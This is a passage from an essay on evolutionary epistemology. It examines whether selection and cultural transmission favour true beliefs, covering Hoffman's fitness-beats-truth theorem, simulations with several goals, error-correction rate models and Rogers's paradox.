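In the paper's example there are three foods, worth 20, 4 and 3. The best food is rare, with a prior of 1/7, and the others have priors of 3/7 each. After one percept the probabilities of the three foods, in that order, are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, and after another they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The truth strategist takes the first percept for the food worth 4 and the second for the food worth 3, so it chooses the first and gets 5 on average. The fitness strategist chooses the second, which is worth 6.6 on average because the rare food is more likely.

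The theorem concerns how often this sort of thing happens. Over all possible fitness functions and priors, it states, the probability that the fitness-only strategy strictly dominates the truth strategy is at least

(|X| − 3) / (|X| − 1),

where |X| is the number of percepts. With 11 percepts the bound is 0.8, and with 101 it is 0.98. Strict domination means that the fitness strategists eventually take over the whole population.

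Part of this is beyond dispute. The fitness-only strategy picks the highest average payoff by definition, so no other way of choosing can average more from the same percepts. The bound is less secure. Domination can fail if both strategies like the same territory best, because then whichever creature chooses second has to settle for something else. The authors therefore count the ways this can happen. With n percepts, they find n ways for the favourites to coincide and n(n − 1)/2 ways of pairing territories, which gives a probability of 2/(n − 1). (Two independent random choices would actually coincide one time in n. That is less often, so the slip does no harm to a lower bound.)

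The main difficulty is that the count treats the two strategies' favourites as unrelated, although both depend on the same probabilities and payoffs. If each percept came from just one world state, the percept would identify that state with certainty, and the two strategies would always agree, however many percepts there were. They would also mostly agree if the states that could produce a percept had similar payoffs. The bound is therefore plausible only if payoffs vary so much from one state to the next that the payoff of the most likely state is no guide to the average. The model allows payoff functions like this, but it is hard to see why most of an animal's needs would follow them.

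### What the truth strategist gets wrong

Suppose a creature perceives a signal that fits three states of the world, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If it follows the signal, it gains nothing in the first state and 10 in either of the others. It can instead take a sure 3 elsewhere. The truth strategist assumes the first state holds because it is the most likely, expects to gain nothing by following the signal, and takes the 3. The fitness strategist calculates an expected gain of 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6 and follows the signal.

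It seems odd to call the loser the one that sees the truth, since it acted as if it had no doubt about a state that had a 60% chance of not being the actual one. A creature that believes exactly what the evidence supports would assign the states probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and would value the signal at 6, as the fitness strategist does. The two are in fact the same strategy, because Prakash and colleagues have the fitness strategist weight its payoffs by the same Bayesian probabilities. If the creature wrongly believed the probabilities were 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, it would value the signal at 2 and take the sure 3, which is half of what it could have had on average. So the theorem shows that ignoring uncertainty lowers payoffs, but not that accuracy does.

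Prakash and colleagues reply that they gave both strategies probabilities about the world only so that the two could compete on equal terms. They think it is a mistake to regard perception as inference about an objective world at all. A creature could indeed manage without the probabilities, because selection could build in the value of 6 as an appetite for the signal.

But a built-in value goes out of date when the creature's needs change. Suppose it is now thirsty, and only the first state has any water, worth 5. The signal is then worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the creature should take the sure 3. A creature with accurate probabilities can work this out, but one with only the built-in 6 will follow the signal unless selection has also given it a separate value for thirst, as it would have to for every other need. The paper argues that its theorem still holds when payoffs change, since both strategies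 face the same payoffs at any moment. This is true only because the fitness strategist knows the current payoffs and can use the probabilities to recalculate.

Hoffman's earlier computer simulations face a related objection. They pitted organisms with *veridical* perception, which preserves the real order of things, against organisms whose perceptions tracked payoffs. In one simulation, both organisms had four perceptual categories for quantities of a resource. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* objects that the veridical organism was "saddled with a useless perceptual system". If middling quantities are best and payoffs fall off equally on both sides, the two central categories are worth the same, and so are the two outer ones. The veridical organism's four categories then distinguish only two levels of payoff, while its rival's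 distinguish four.

Hoffman and colleagues respond in the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that they tested every possible definition of veridical perception and none could compete with perceptions sufficiently tuned to fitness. But the same commentary also criticises the simulations for confusing perception with behaviour, because what a simulated organism sees determines what it does. Testing more definitions of veridical perception does not answer that objection. An animal that can see the same thing and act differently on different occasions can use information that would be useless to a simulated organism with one fixed response.

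### One way of seeing, many goals

Suppose the imaginary frog also has to eat, and the best fly larvae live in fresh water. A frog that can't tell very fresh pools from very salty ones can still choose a good place for its eggs, but it will often go to the wrong place for food. Berke and colleagues therefore ran simulations like Hoffman's, but with more than one goal.

The simulated world has eleven levels of a resource, and each creature sees every level as either red or green. A creature's perception counts as veridical if all its red levels lie on one side of all its green ones, so that the colours mean "more" and "less". Each run starts with 1,000 creatures with random perception, which is not veridical in about 99% of them. In each generation, every creature makes 100 choices among two to eleven options. It knows which goal currently matters and picks the colour with the higher expected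 payoff for that goal, but it can't change which levels look red. Creatures leave offspring in proportion to their total payoffs, and the colour of each level has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in an offspring. The simulation leaves out goals for which more is always better or always worse, since these would automatically favour veridical perception.

With a single goal, the most common kind of perception after 1,500 generations was veridical in only 8% of 1,000 runs, much as Hoffman would predict. The figure was 12% with five randomly chosen goals, passed 50% by 200 goals and reached 97% with 2,000. Randomly chosen goals are often nearly the same, however, and selection can favour accuracy with far fewer goals if they differ enough. A further set of runs used just two goals and varied how much their payoff curves overlapped. About 10% of runs ended with veridical perception when the curves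 were almost identical, 91% when they overlapped by about one half, and 100% when they overlapped by about one tenth.

The result depends on perception staying the same when goals change. If pools looked different to the frog when it was hungry, it could see them inaccurately in one way that helped it eat and in another that helped it lay eggs. Berke and colleagues think human vision does not change with our goals like this. For example, we still see one of the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion as longer after measuring them. They admit that the general claim is very controversial. They also assume that similar amounts of a resource have similar payoffs. They accept that Hoffman's theory might fit an animal with few goals, perhaps a dung beetle that has only one use for its ball of dung.

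"Veridical" also has a weak sense in these simulations. The typical winner can only tell more of something from less, with the boundary near the middle of the scale. And because the programmers built in the order of the levels, no such simulation can test Hoffman's suspicion that space and time are fictions. It can only show that when a world has an order, creatures with varied goals tend to evolve perceptions that preserve that order.

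Some information is useless until a creature combines it with other information. *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* (Martínez, 2019) uses such information in a family of counterexamples to Hoffman's theory, and a model in *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) contains a simple instance. The model's world has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the task is to say whether the two digits differ. A creature that knows only one digit is right half the time, the same as if it guessed, but one that knows both is always right. Similarly, if berries are safe when they are red and soft or green and hard, neither colour nor texture alone helps a creature tell which are safe. A creature that perceived only what each sign was worth by itself would ignore both, so it needs to perceive the colour and texture themselves.

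Movement is probably the most important case of varied goals. Worden (2024), in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that fitness beats truth only for animals with very few choices of action. A bee can move in countless ways, and its best next move depends on where things are. Worden points out that how strongly selection acts on a choice depends on how often an animal makes it and how much a mistake reduces its fitness. Animals have had to choose their movements every waking second for over 500 million years, and the geometry of space has not changed in that time.

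Worden's computer program shows how an animal can get locations from poor data. A bee sees an object from one point, flies on a little, and sees it from another, so the object must be near where the two lines of sight cross. A bat does something similar with echoes. An echo's delay gives the object's distance, and its shift in pitch gives the object's direction relative to the bat's flight. Both methods assume that most things stay still while the animal moves. That happens to be true, but if it weren't, the animals would get locations badly wrong.

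Worden concludes that animals' models of nearby space are almost as good as their senses allow. That goes well beyond his evidence, which includes informal observations such as how skilfully tiny insects land on uneven surfaces. His own calculations suggest that noise in neural memory would make the models much worse. He proposes that the brain may avoid this by storing locations in a wave, which is very speculative. But the argument against Hoffman works even if the models are much less accurate than Worden claims, because a bee that is badly wrong about where a flower is will not land on it.

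### What accuracy costs

The models so far leave out the energy a brain uses to be accurate. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues use their four-state world to separate two reasons why a creature might do better with less information. They measure information in bits, where one bit is what you learn by finding out which of two equally likely possibilities is true.

Even when extra information carries no penalty, a creature with more of it can be right less often. Suppose the task is to name the first digit. A creature that can only tell 00 and 01 from 10 and 11 has one bit of information and is always right. A creature that recognises 01 and 11 but confuses 00 with 10 has 1.5 bits on average, yet can be right only 75% of the time, because 00 and 10 start with different digits. The first creature does better because it draws the distinction the task requires, not because it knows less. The paper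 checks all 135 cases, across the model's three tasks, in which one creature draws every distinction another does and more. When information carried no penalty and each creature responded as well as it could, the better informed one did better in 90 cases and equally well in 45. It never did worse, because it could always ignore the extra distinctions.

The other reason is that each bit of information carries a penalty. A creature that can't tell any of the four states apart names the first digit correctly half the time. One that recognises only 11 is right 75% of the time and has about 0.81 bits. The extra information raises its score by 0.25 before the penalty, so it is worth having only if the penalty per bit is less than 0.25 / 0.81, or about 0.31. Above that level, selection would favour the creature with no information, if offspring increased in step with score minus penalty. That is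 a further assumption, since the model doesn't include reproduction.

Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, study which distinctions a creature should give up when information takes a lot of resources to process. They rate every confusion by how much it harms the creature. Taking a tiger for a bush is very harmful, but taking a tiger for a lion hardly matters, so an efficient creature would use one category for both big cats. In their simulations, a creature can reduce hundreds of states to a few dozen categories and still keep the average harm from its errors to 1% of what random guessing would cause. If a creature can tolerate some errors, the number of categories it needs stops growing as its world becomes more complex, but if it tries to avoid even the least harmful confusions, the amount of information it has to process keeps growing.

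These results suggest that selection will leave creatures ignorant of most things, but a creature can be ignorant without having false beliefs. A creature with one category for lions and tigers may believe only that a big cat is near, which is true in both cases. A mind that sorts the world very coarsely can therefore still be highly reliable.

### Better safe than sorry

Another argument concerns the animal that flees at every rustle. Since missing a predator is so much more harmful than a false alarm, selection might favour animals that too readily believe a predator is near. In his 2001 paper, *When Is It Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?*, Christopher Stephens examined these "better safe than sorry" cases and rightly asked under what conditions selection favours true beliefs.

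Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that a rustle comes from a predator. Fleeing lowers an animal's fitness by 1 unit, and being caught lowers it by 100. An animal that stays loses 0.1 × 100 = 10 units on average, so it should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.01. An animal that correctly believes the chance is 0.1 will therefore flee, and so will one that is certain there is a predator. They do equally well, so selection does not favour the false belief.

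Exaggerating the danger is harmless only when the animal loses little by escaping. Suppose the same rustle comes while the animal is in its burrow with its young, and it can escape only by abandoning them, a loss of 30. If it stays still, it loses 10 on average. The accurate animal stays, but the one that is certain of a predator leaves, and so loses 20 more on average than it had to.

The false belief does have the advantage if an animal can act only on what it thinks more likely than not. Such an animal would repeat the truth strategist's mistake of treating a 0.1 chance as no chance. It would stay and lose 10 on average, while the alarmist would run and lose 1. Whether real animals make this mistake is an empirical question. In *Our Evolving Beliefs About Evolved Misbelief*, a reply to commentators on their earlier article, McKay and Dennett report that some commentators think false beliefs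 produce the right behaviour more effectively than cautious policies do, while others think that what looks like false belief may just be a policy. McKay and Dennett leave the matter open until someone can compare how much of a brain's resources each would use.

Perception gives similar cases. A contributor to Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, describes Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, and so has a better chance of surviving. An animal that saw the distance correctly could do just as well by running sooner, so the example needs a reason why selection would change the perception rather than the response. The same contributor mentions work by Adrienne Prettyman on real distortions in human spatial vision that help us tell things apart. These are harder to dismiss, and they suggest that selection may sometimes favour finer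 comparisons over correct absolute values, so that "this is farther than that" is more reliable than "this is 30 feet away".

### Beliefs that help by being false

McKay and Dennett start by presuming that true beliefs help and false ones harm, and then look for exceptions. They find only one good candidate, *positive illusions*, which are overly favourable views of oneself and those close to one. If both players in a match believe they will win, at least one is wrong, but the confidence may help them both.

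The evidence for positive illusions is weaker than its reputation suggests. People tend to rate themselves above average, but for some skills most people *are* above average. A few terrible drivers, for example, can pull the mean below most drivers' skill level. McKay and Dennett reply that the effect also appears for traits without such a lopsided distribution. Researchers disagree about whether it appears in all cultures. The players also may not need the false belief. Each could believe truly that they *can* win and try just as hard, although McKay and Dennett think good players often do believe that they *will* win.

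In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) show how false beliefs could spread through a population without making anyone more confident. Their simulated agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can give up some of its own payoff to help the other. Whatever the other player does, an agent gets more by not helping, but two agents who help each other do better than two who don't. Each of the 500 agents has three neighbours on a network. The real payoffs determine who reproduces, but the agents don't know them. Each agent inherits a belief about the payoffs, with occasional mutations, and does whatever seems best given that belief. Over its life, an agent plays about 30 times and learns how often its neighbours help.

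When helping gave the neighbour 13/3 times what the helper lost, most agents came to believe that the payoffs made helping the only rational choice. No agent had a correct view of the game, and cooperation was high. When the benefit was only 19/9 times the loss, most agents evolved roughly correct beliefs and cooperated much less. The false beliefs could last when the benefit was larger because offspring settle near their parents, so helpers tend to have helpers as neighbours. A single agent that suddenly saw the real payoffs could exploit its neighbours and do better than before, at least for a while.

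This is a real example of selection favouring error over truth even though accuracy carries no penalty, but the model is limited in what it can show. According to the paper, an agent's inherited payoffs might represent emotional biases, such as a dislike of inequality, as well as false beliefs. An agent that knew the real payoffs but cared about its neighbours would behave the same way. So the model shows that selection can favour agents who act as if the game were different, whether or not their beliefs are false. As Plantinga's example of Paul showed, it is hard to tell a strange belief from a strange desire by looking at behaviour.

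The agents also can't learn about payoffs. They carefully track what their neighbours do, but never compare their expected payoffs with their actual ones. An agent that could make this comparison might discover its mistake, and the cooperation that depended on the mistake might then break down. A population might therefore do better if its members did not correct some of their errors, which would be a problem for anyone who relies on learning to make beliefs truer.

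### When accuracy pays

Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, derive a general result that favours accuracy. They treat each type of organism as a forecast, which gives a probability to each state that the environment might be in. A type's fitness in a given state is proportional to the probability it gave that state. Over many generations, its average growth rate is then

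ln α − H − D,

where α measures how generous the environment is and H how unpredictable it is. These are the same for every type. D measures how far the type's forecast is from the true probabilities, and it is zero only if the forecast is exactly right. The type with the most accurate forecast therefore wins in the long run.

A plant might live where 70% of years are wet and produce seeds that each suit either wet or dry years. One type of the plant makes 70% of its seeds for wet years, and another makes 90%. The second type does better in wet years, but it does so badly in dry years that the first outgrows it by about 17% a generation on average, and by a factor of more than four over ten generations.

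The result assumes that fitness is proportional to the probability a type assigns to what actually happens, so it is less general than it looks. Under that assumption, selection favours accuracy almost by definition. A plant's "forecast" is also only the mix of seeds it makes, and nobody would say that the plant believes anything. But the result does fit the three-state signal, since in both cases matching the real probabilities works better than committing entirely to the most likely state.

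For creatures that have beliefs, whether selection favours accuracy probably depends most on how varied the uses of those beliefs are. *Between Interface and Truth*, a 2026 preprint, concludes that when a creature perceives in one fixed way for all its tasks, selection preserves exactly the distinctions those tasks require. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) quotes the similar view that true beliefs are useful for nearly any purpose, whereas false beliefs may work for one purpose but "their success is not robust".

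We should therefore expect selection to favour accurate beliefs about a subject if a creature uses them for many different purposes and if similar states of the world have similar consequences. The creature must also be able to guard against an unlikely danger without believing that the danger is present, and the information must be worth the resources it requires. These conditions probably hold for beliefs about where things are, how big they are and which of them move, at least in animals that do many things. They are less likely to hold for people's opinions of their own talents or for beliefs about hidden causes.

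Selection can also favour a creature that checks its own beliefs. McKay and Dennett observe that fast ways of thinking that use few resources produce many errors, so an animal with resources to spare benefits from a second system that monitors the results, discards the bad ones and changes method if it can. They advise a designer to "oversimplify and self-monitor". Such a creature might start with poor guesses about many things and still improve on them during its life.

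## The tipping-point argument: a model of learning and inheritance

A creature that corrects its own mistakes does nothing for anyone else's beliefs if the corrections die with it. So the reply from learning needs inheritance as well. The tipping-point argument combines the two:

1. During their lives, the members of a population correct their false beliefs at a higher rate than they corrupt their true ones.
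2. They pass on the resulting beliefs, and the next generation starts from these.
3. So the share of true beliefs rises from generation to generation until most of the population's beliefs are true.

This argument is a reconstruction. Philosophers have published parts of it, but apparently nobody has published the whole argument with rates and a tipping point. Wittwer (2010), in *Naturalism, Evolution and Culture*, comes fairly close. Plantinga complains that evolution is blind, and Wittwer replies that cultural evolution is not. Cultural evolution includes what Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two leading theorists of the subject, call *guided variation*, in which people change their beliefs in the light of experience and others then learn the changed beliefs from them. Wittwer's examples are the discovery of how to use fire and Homer's *Odyssey*, which set the standard for epic poetry for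 centuries. The *Odyssey* somewhat weakens his case, because it guided Homer's imitators but did not lead them to truer beliefs. In a note, Wittwer concedes that guided variation is not enough to make human faculties reliable.

Boudry and Vlerick come closer still. They accuse Plantinga of a "foundationalist fallacy", assuming that if the foundations of our knowledge are at all shaky, everything above them must collapse. They borrow a reply from the philosopher John Clendinnen. If three claims support one another, someone can start with weak confidence in one, use it to gain some confidence in the other two, and then return to the first with more confidence. Boudry and Vlerick think that people have done something like this over many generations, starting from everyday logic and basic perception. But they do not work out how fast people must correct their errors for this to succeed, or what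 would happen if people spoiled true beliefs faster than they corrected false ones.

### Two rates

Let q be the share of a population's beliefs that are true. The *correction rate* c is the share of false beliefs that learning turns true in one generation, and the *corruption rate* d is the share of true beliefs that it turns false. A generation that inherits a true share of q keeps q(1 − d) and gains (1 − q)c by correcting errors, so it passes on

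q′ = q(1 − d) + (1 − q)c.

The share stops changing when gains equal losses, that is, when (1 − q)c = qd. Solving for q gives c/(c + d), which is more than one half only if c is greater than d.

Suppose c is 0.10, d is 0.04, and the share of the founders' beliefs that are true is only 0.20. The first generation corrects 10% of the false beliefs, which adds 0.08 to the share, and corrupts 4% of the true ones, which subtracts 0.008, so it ends at 0.272. The second generation starts there and reaches 0.334. The share passes one half in the sixth generation and settles near 0.71. If every generation instead started at 0.20, it would learn at the same rates but end at only about 0.27.

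The starting share has no effect on where the population ends up. Even if the founders were wrong about everything, their descendants would reach 0.71. This helps someone answering Plantinga, because selection need not have given the founders any true beliefs, only the ability to learn at these rates. But it also means that a population starting at 0.9 will fall to 0.71, even though c is greater than d, because it has many more true beliefs to corrupt than false ones to correct.

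The term "tipping point" is also too dramatic, because nothing sudden happens at one half. If c is 0.051 and d is 0.049, the population settles at 0.51, and if we swap the two rates, it settles at 0.49. One half is also a low standard for reliability. Plantinga calls a faculty reliable only if "the great bulk" of its beliefs are true. To reach the three quarters he uses in his calculation, c must be at least three times d, and to reach nine tenths, it must be at least nine times d. The population in the earlier example falls just short of three quarters.

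To be reliable, a population's beliefs must also change when the facts do, and in the model they do this fairly well. If the population moves to a new country where all its old beliefs are false, and keeps learning at the same rates, its beliefs will be mostly true again in the eighth generation. Animals born believing that water lies to the east would never recover from such a move. But eight human generations is about two centuries, and if the facts changed this completely every five generations, the share of true beliefs would never pass 0.38.

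### Copying loss

So far, children have inherited beliefs perfectly. Suppose instead that a share m of true beliefs fail to pass intact, and that children end up with false ones in their place. Suppose also that a false belief stays false however badly children copy it, since there are usually many more ways of being wrong than of being right. The next generation then starts from (1 − m)q, and after learning it has

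q′ = c + (1 − m)(1 − c − d)q.

The share of true beliefs settles at c / [1 − (1 − m)(1 − c − d)], which exceeds one half only if m is below (c − d)/(1 − c − d). With the same rates as before, that limit is 0.06/0.86, or about 7%. If children garble 10% of the true beliefs, the final share is about 0.44, so the population stays mostly wrong even though learners in every generation correct errors at 2.5 times the rate they introduce them.

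| Generation | Perfect copying | 10% copying loss | Every generation starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1st | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 3rd | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 6th | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 20th | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Long run | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The final share of true beliefs also depends on what happens when a belief is lost. If children who fail to pick up a true belief guess instead, and one guess in five is right, the net loss is 8% and the final share is 0.48. If they forget true and false beliefs equally often, without guessing, the share does not change, though they know less than their parents did.

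Copying loss also changes which kind of learner does best. Vlerick and Broadbent, in *Evolution and Epistemic Justification*, point out that a careless method can deliver more truth than a careful one if it uses fewer resources. For example, people who ignore base rates (how common something is to begin with) make some mistakes, but they may have time to make many more judgements. The learners above are the careless kind. Careful learners might correct only 2% of their false beliefs in a generation but never corrupt a true one. With perfect copying, the careful learners will eventually be right about everything. But if 0.2 of their beliefs are true at the start, they need 24 generations to pass one half and 51 to overtake the careless learners. They are also much more vulnerable to copying loss. If children garble 3% of true beliefs, the careful population settles at 0.40 and the careless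 one at 0.60.

So slow learners need very accurate copying, which may be rare. According to *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020), it evolves under stricter conditions than rough copying does.

### Asking two other people

In these equations, beliefs pass only from one generation to the next. But people also learn from others of their own generation, and some models, such as the one in *Evolution of beliefs in social networks* (2022), include both kinds of transmission. Even a very simple model with both behaves quite differently from the equations above.

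Suppose that children copy beliefs perfectly, but that people change their minds about a question only after asking two others at random. Someone with a false belief has a probability of q² of meeting two people who both hold the true one, and then switches with probability c. Someone with the true belief has a probability of (1 − q)² of meeting two people who are both wrong, and then switches with probability d. The gain in true beliefs is c(1 − q)q² and the loss is dq(1 − q)², so

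q′ = q + q(1 − q)[cq − d(1 − q)].

The expression in square brackets is zero when q = d/(c + d). The share of true beliefs eventually rises to one if it starts above this value and falls to zero if it starts below. With c at 0.10 and d at 0.04, the tipping point is about 0.29. The population that started at 0.2 and recovered in the earlier model now moves towards having only false beliefs, even though c is still greater than d. A population that starts at 0.30 recovers, but takes more than 80 generations to pass one half.

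This result is less bleak for two reasons. First, the equation treats every question alike, but a population may start with more knowledge of some matters than of others. Suppose that 35% of people are right about half of the questions and 5% are right about the rest. The average is still 20%, but the true belief prevails on the questions where 35% started out right, so the population ends up right about half the questions. Second, the equation assumes that people learn only from each other. If experience corrected as few as 3 false beliefs in 1,000 each generation, and corrupted no true ones, true beliefs would eventually prevail from any starting share, though this would take a very long time.

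The model is closely related to a theorem that the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. An odd number n of judges vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs from k = (n + 1)/2 to n and C(n, k) has the same meaning as before. If p is more than one half, this probability approaches 1 as the number of judges grows, and if p is less than one half, it approaches 0. With 101 judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

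With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The equation for asking two other people gives the same figure when q is 0.6 and both c and d are 1, because someone who always gives way when both others disagree with them adopts the majority view of the three. Lower values of d make people slower to abandon the truth than to accept it, which is why the tipping point can be below one half.

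Taking a majority vote therefore improves accuracy only when the judges are already better than chance. If Plantinga were right that each of a creature's beliefs is as likely to be false as true, a vote among such creatures would be no better than a coin toss. If a bias led most of them to the same wrong answer, the vote would be less reliable than the judgment of one creature picked at random.

### Shared errors

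Condorcet's result depends heavily on the judges being independent. If all 101 judges take their answer from one teacher who is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right only 60% of the time. If they instead follow the teacher on 30% of questions and judge independently on the rest, the majority is right about 87% of the time, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 88%.

People can also share errors without copying each other. Fitelson and Sober mention research suggesting that human reasoning follows rules of thumb that lead to systematic error. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on four fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, where a shared bias misleads them. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall. But the majority will be right about almost all of the easier questions and wrong about almost all of the others, so it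 gets about 80% right instead of 98%.

Oddly, a shared source can help the truth when few people know it. Suppose that the two people you ask always agree, because one of them taught the other. The chance that both are right is then q, not q², and the equation becomes

q′ = q + q(1 − q)(c − d).

As long as c is greater than d, truth now spreads from any starting share above zero. Requiring two independent opinions protects the majority view whether it is true or false, so it hinders the spread of a few people's discoveries as well as a few people's mistakes.

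### Why would learners correct more than they corrupt?

If experience rewards only usefulness, it is not obvious why c should be greater than d. The Victorian mathematician William Clifford, whom Boudry and Vlerick quote, thought that a real belief always guides action and that "those very actions supply a test of its truth". This helps, because someone whose action fails has a reason to reconsider the belief behind it. But an action can succeed despite a false belief or fail through bad luck despite a true one, and someone who drops a false belief still has to find the true one.

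We can put these three things into the model. Suppose that people test each belief once in a generation, and that a false belief fails the test with probability s and a true one with probability f. They replace any belief that fails with a different answer to the same question. If the question has only one true answer, replacing a true belief always produces a false one, but replacing a false belief produces a true one only with some probability g. Then c = sg and d = f, so learners correct more than they corrupt only if

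s × g > f.

Marques Segundo compares a reliable way of forming beliefs to a watchman who recognises most of the criminals on a wanted list and rarely arrests anyone innocent. He suggests rough standards of a 95% chance of a correct detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a learner detects false beliefs as well as the watchman detects criminals, s is 0.95 and f is 0.05. If one replacement in ten is true, c is 0.095, d is 0.05, and the population settles at about 0.66. If only one in twenty-five is true, c falls to 0.038 and the population settles at about 0.43. Even people who are excellent at detecting their mistakes can remain mostly wrong if few of their replacement beliefs are true.

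Plantinga worries about false beliefs that work just as well as true ones. In that case s equals f, and c cannot be greater than d because g cannot be greater than 1. Learning from success would then leave a population right at most half the time, and only about 9% of the time with one true replacement in ten. The tipping-point argument therefore needs false beliefs to fail more often than true ones, by a wide enough margin to make up for all the bad replacements.

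This seems a safe assumption for beliefs about where water is or which berries are poisonous, because people who are wrong about such things usually find out. Vlerick and Broadbent make a similar demand, using a test from the philosopher Peter Lipton: "if the conclusion had not been true, you would have noticed". They stress that we have to find out empirically, for each faculty and each subject, whether a belief passes.

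Whether people would notice an error depends on what they experience as well as how well they think. In *Convergence of knowledge in a cultural evolution model with population structure* (2019), each idea has a score for how well it explains a given experience. The idea that the Earth is flat scores 1 when the Earth looks flat and 0 when it looks round, as when a boat vanishes behind the horizon. Farmers far from the sea would almost never have an experience that counted against a flat Earth, so their correction rate on this question would be close to zero even if they reasoned as well as sailors.

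### What counts as one belief?

The tipping-point argument must address the problem of how to count beliefs, because its conclusion is about the share of beliefs that are true. Fitelson and Sober set this problem aside because their criticism of Plantinga doesn't depend on solving it.

Suppose a herd could be in any of ten places. It is at the river, but a hunter thinks it is at the lake. If we count only his answer to "Where is the herd?", none of his beliefs are true. If we count his belief about each place, he is wrong about the lake and the river but right about the other eight, so 80% are true. He will walk to the wrong place whichever way we count. We can still compare a population with its own past if we keep the same list of questions, but whether more than half of its beliefs are true may depend on which questions we choose.

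The correction rate also depends on how we count long, complicated beliefs. Wittwer divides a belief about "tiger creatures", held by Plantinga's tribe, into three parts: that there is a created tiger, that it is approaching and that it is dangerous. If there is no God, only the first part is false, and the other two keep the tribe alive. He imagines a member called Mary who becomes an atheist and runs from tigers exactly as before. If we count whole beliefs, nearly everything Mary thinks about the things around her turns from false to true at once, which would look like an enormous correction rate. But she has corrected only one mistake if we count the parts, and correcting it made no difference to her chances of survival.

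The model also assumes that people never form new beliefs. Suppose instead that a tenth of each generation's beliefs are new guesses, and that a fifth of these are true. Even if people copy perfectly, and correct and corrupt their other beliefs at the original rates, the share of true beliefs settles at about 0.49. A curious people might therefore hold mostly false beliefs because they keep asking new questions, while a duller people who learned no better but never asked new questions would reach 0.71. It would be strange to conclude that the duller people had better minds.

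Averaging the rates for different subjects can also mislead. Suppose that half of a population's beliefs are about practical matters, with c at 0.20 and d at 0.02, and half are about hidden causes, with c at 0.01 and d at 0.04. The practical beliefs settle at 0.91 and the beliefs about hidden causes at 0.20, for an overall average of about 0.55. If we averaged the rates before putting them into the equation, we would predict 0.78.

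Vlerick and Broadbent warn against "domain-switching", or arguing that our faculties are reliable about science because they are reliable about everyday matters. The same mistake is easy to make about learning. A fishing village might take a few weeks to correct a false belief about when the tide turns, but might go on believing a false explanation of the tides for a thousand years.

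## Models of cultural transmission: does passing beliefs on make them truer?

The equations for correction and corruption leave out who learns from whom, and whether people do better to find things out for themselves or copy others. Anthropologists, biologists and psychologists have modelled both. Few of their models include truth. Most track a behaviour or skill and score it by how much it benefits whoever has it, so for each model we have to ask whether true beliefs would spread along with the useful behaviour.

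### Copying in a changing world

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, invented a species called the snerdwump to test the assumption that culture must benefit any species that evolves it. The snerdwump's environment is always in one of two states, each with its own right behaviour. A snerdwump that behaves correctly has fitness w + b, and one that does not has w − b. In each generation, an environmental disturbance occurs with probability u, after which the two states are equally likely.

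Some snerdwumps are individual learners. They investigate the environment and always behave correctly, but investigating uses up a fraction c of the benefit (rats that try new foods sometimes poison themselves, for example), so their fitness is w + b(1 − c). The others are social learners, who copy a random member of the previous generation. If copying is free and a share p of the population are copiers, a copier's fitness settles at

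w + b(1 − p)(1 − u) / [1 − p(1 − u)].

Suppose that w and b are both 1, that investigating uses up half the benefit, and that the environment changes in one generation out of ten. Individual learners then have a fitness of 1.5. The first copier has a fitness of 1.9, because everyone it could copy checked the environment only a generation ago. Copiers therefore spread, but as they become more common, more of them copy other copiers, whose information is older, and their fitness falls. They stop spreading when they make up 89% of the population, because their fitness is then 1.5, the same as that of individual learners. Average fitness is therefore also 1.5, the same as before anyone copied, a result called Rogers's paradox.

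The result is worse for truth than for fitness. Suppose each behaviour expresses a belief about the state of the environment. When everyone investigated, all these beliefs were true. At the new equilibrium, individual learners are still right but only 75% of copiers are, so 78% of the population has a true belief. Selection doesn't stop this decline, because copiers gain as much fitness by not investigating as they lose through their mistakes. The more fitness an individual loses by investigating, the more error remains at equilibrium. If investigating used up 90% of the benefit, only about 56% of the population would be right, which is hardly better than guessing.

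Copiers do better in a stable world, but it has to be very stable. Rogers calculates that for 95% of all snerdwumps to behave correctly when 90% of them copy, the environment can change only once every 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

Rogers did not think this described human culture, and he listed what the model leaves out. Snerdwumps don't prefer to copy successful individuals, can't decide when to copy, and never improve on what they have copied. In the terms of the earlier model, the copiers' correction rate is zero. So the paradox is an objection to copying without correction, but the reply from learning relies on both.

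### Copying first and checking afterwards

*Model 18*, an online tutorial on these models, gives the example of wild mushrooms. Eating the ones your neighbour eats is safer than trying them at random, provided your neighbour isn't sick or dead. Rogers's copiers never check how the individuals they copy are doing.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, added learners who check what they copy. A critical social learner copies first and investigates only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. This strategy always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure individual learning. It is also more realistic than Rogers's two fixed types. The textbook chapter *Rogers' paradox* points out that most animals that can learn for themselves can also learn from others, probably using the same mechanisms.

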